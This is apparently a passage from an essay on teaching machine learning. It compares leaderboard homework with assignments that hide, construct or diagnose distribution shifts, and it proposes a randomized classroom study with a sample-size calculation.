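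In one of their examples, students train a network on the handwritten digits in MNIST, draw a few digits in a painting program, and find that the network misreads them. Some conclude that the network has overfitted, but Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli explain that the new drawings are too far from the training data. Mistaking this distribution shift for overfitting suggests the wrong remedy. Stronger regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, will not necessarily help a network read digits drawn with a mouse.

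Even teachers find it difficult to distinguish overfitting from failure on very different data. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli propose an exercise in which students test one model on its standard test set, on images from the internet and on their own pictures. They write that this can show that any model can overfit, depending on the test data, but their checklist for students describes failure on very different data as "not exactly an overfitting problem". The exercise would probably work better if students first had to decide which of the two problems they were seeing.

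The paper ranks the misconceptions roughly by frequency but gives no counts, and its examples come from the two teachers' own students. It doesn't compare students who used benchmark suites with those who didn't, so it isn't evidence that suites narrow students' idea of distribution shift.

### A leaderboard homework that includes a shift

National Taiwan University's 2022 homework on domain adaptation has both a leaderboard and a real distribution shift. Students receive labelled photographs and unlabelled drawings and must train a network to classify the drawings. The shift resembles the one between styles in PACS, but the homework uses its own data rather than DomainBed, WILDS or any of the other named suites.

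The university set a domain adaptation homework again a year later. NTU's *Machine Learning HW11* (2023), the assignment handout, explains that 3D images are expensive to label, so a developer might want to train a model on simulated images instead. Students upload their predictions to Kaggle and hand in code and a report.

In the 2022 homework, the leaderboard counts towards the grade, but students also answer written questions about feature plots. They make these plots by reducing the network's features for each image to two dimensions, so that every image becomes a point. Colouring the points by domain shows whether drawings lie among photographs, and colouring them by class shows whether the network separates the kinds of object.

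These plots can reveal problems that the score doesn't identify. Suppose a network mixes the two domains perfectly but puts drawn cats among photographed dogs. The plot by domain looks like a success, but accuracy on the drawings is poor. A student who only watches the leaderboard sees a low number and tries another setting, while one who has to explain the result will learn that the classes have to match as well as the domains.

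The homework still specifies the shift in advance. Students get the unlabeled drawings at the start and know they will be tested on them. They can learn a lot about why a network fails on drawings, but they don't have to anticipate a shift they haven't been told about.

How much a ranking distracts students from explaining their results probably depends on how much it counts toward the grade. In a data course in 2021–22, Tkalčič gave up to 90 points for beating a series of baselines and up to 10 for rank. Finishing first instead of fifth was worth 4 points, while beating the third baseline after the second was worth 35. This gives students less reason to compete over tiny differences at the top, but luck matters more near a baseline, where a good random seed could be worth 35 points.

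### Assignments that go beyond listed shifts

Alternatively, instructors can reveal the test shift only after students have frozen their models. By a deadline, each student submits a trained model and a short prediction of where it will fail. The instructor then releases the shifted data, and students run their models once and explain the results. SAIL-ON's evaluators similarly hid novelties from developers.

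Hiding the test data makes it impossible to tune a model to it, but the instructor needs data that students can't find online, such as new photographs taken on campus. Scoring is automatic, and everyone faces the same data, so results are comparable within a class, but not between years, because students will tell the next class what the shift was and the instructor will have to find another. A student may also do well by luck, for example by having trained on blurred images before a test that turns out to be blurry. Giving marks for the prediction and the explanation would reduce this problem. No classroom study seems to have evaluated the design.

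Students could also construct a shift that breaks a classmate's model. ANLI, a dataset in the Berkeley lecture, is a useful example to follow. Its annotators wrote sentences to fool a language model, and each sentence had to relate to a given text in a specified way, such as contradicting it. When the model misjudged a sentence, other people checked that it did relate to the text in that way. The researchers then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

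In a class, it matters most that other people check each submission, because otherwise the easiest way to break an image classifier is to submit a picture that nobody could identify. Students would also need to describe the change in a sentence and show that it affects several images, because an error on one strange photograph may not reflect any general change.

The nearest evidence comes from younger students. *Not Just Training, Also Testing* (Morales-Navarro, Shah and Kafai, 2023) describes a two-week workshop in which 11 teenagers aged 13 to 15 built projects around small classifiers of sounds, poses or images and tested each other's projects. In 50 cases, the classifier gave a different answer from the one the tester expected. The teenagers attributed 26% of the failures to a lack of variety in the training data, 26% to too little data, 22% to the conditions in which the data was collected,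 and 6% to badly chosen classes.

Some of their explanations would fit well in a university lecture on distribution shift. One tester noticed that a face mask could confuse an image classifier, because its maker had worn a mask in some of the training pictures for one class. Another found that a toy recognized words only in a quiet room. Its makers had recorded their examples in the gardens. The teenagers identified these problems without being given a list that mentioned masks or room noise.

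This evidence is encouraging but limited. The workshop had no comparison group, so the teenagers might have found as many problems by testing their own models. The researchers coded the failures together until they agreed, so they could not report how often independent coders would agree. They scheduled the testing sessions and supplied worksheets because earlier studies had found that young people rarely tested their models unprompted. In one of those studies, a student whose model misclassified a movement changed the movement instead of the model.

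For a university course, the main burden is checking the labels. If 30 students each submit ten examples and two classmates check every label, the class has to make 600 judgements. Results are also hard to compare, because a weak model is easier to break than a strong one, so an instructor could also have everyone attack the same reference model. Like the photographs in ImageNet-A, the examples would reveal weaknesses without showing how often they matter in use.

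The third option is to grade students on how well they diagnose a flawed result instead of on their leaderboard rank. Fraida Fund, an instructor who wrote with Moosvi, gives students published results that depend on leaked test data. The students reproduce the impressive score, then evaluate the model correctly and find that it predicts much less well or not at all. In another of her cases, the published model's error looks small until students discover that predicting the average every time does about as well. Moosvi and colleagues report that students become sceptical of results that look too good, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

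The same approach would work for distribution shift. Students could receive a model that fails at a new hospital and write a report on whether the patients, the scanner or the definition of the disease had changed. The instructor could choose the cause in advance, so that there is a right answer to mark against. Someone still has to read the reports, which takes 20 hours for 60 reports at 20 minutes each, and two markers may disagree about how to mark a plausible but wrong explanation.

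Generative AI creates another problem for written diagnoses, because students can get help from it. None of the six instructors felt confident that their policies on it worked. Many of them give assessments in an online environment with real data and no internet access, which would suit a diagnosis well. Instructors can also ask for spoken explanations. *Game time* (2018) recommends having students explain their approach to the class, as its instructors did in their prediction contest. Polak and Cook suggest adding a report or video to a competition. An instructor could then keep the leaderboard for motivation and give most of the marks for the explanation.

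### A proposed study

No study seems to have compared these assignments with a leaderboard. The following is a proposed design for one:

1. Randomly assign course sections to one of two assignments that use the same dataset from a suite and take the same number of hours. In one, students compete for the highest score. In the other, they construct a shift that breaks a classmate's model and diagnose the failure.
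2. Before and after the assignment, describe to every student a system that the course has not covered, such as an app that identifies birds by their calls, and ask for up to five ways it might fail after release.
3. Have two coders, who don't know which assignment a student did, independently compare each answer with a list of the kinds of change covered in the course. The researchers must fix this list before they see any answers.
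4. Compare the share of students in each group who name at least one kind of change that is not on the list.

For example, if the list included noise and new locations, "traffic" and "another country" would count as listed. A student might get credit for realizing that users will play recordings to attract birds, and that the app will therefore change the calls it later records.

*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) shows that coding of this kind is feasible. Researchers sorted the explanations students gave for a language model's faults before and after training a small model themselves. Misconceptions, such as the belief that the model searches the web, fell from 37 mentions to 10, and explanations based on training data became significantly more common (z = 5.09). The proposed study would add random assignment, which makes it easier to attribute a change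 to the exercise.

The number of students needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 50% of the leaderboard group and 70% of the other group would name an unlisted kind of change. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.7 and their average p̄ = 0.6, n is about 93. This calculation assumes that students' answers are independent, but students in the same section share a teacher and talk to each other. To allow for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students per section and ρ is the share of the variation in answers due to differences between sections. The table uses sections of 25 students.

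| ρ | Students needed per group | Sections per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 138 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 205 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 317 | 13 |

Few courses have 18 sections, so several universities would probably have to take part. Researchers could instead randomize individual students, as Polak and Cook did, but then classmates with different assignments would compare notes. A class the size of Polak and Cook's would also be too small, because with about 30 students per group, the study would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%.

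One objection is that students who have just spent weeks inventing shifts will be better at listing them, even if their idea of shift hasn't changed. To test this, the researchers could repeat the question some months later and add a practical task that asks students to find a planted fault of a kind neither assignment included. A finding of no difference would not rule out a smaller effect, which a study this size could easily miss. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take almost 390 students per group, even before accounting for the grouping of students into sections.

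Both groups would use data from a suite, so the study would test the effect of the assignment, not the suite. To test the suite's effect as well, the researchers would need additional groups that do the same assignments with data from outside any suite.
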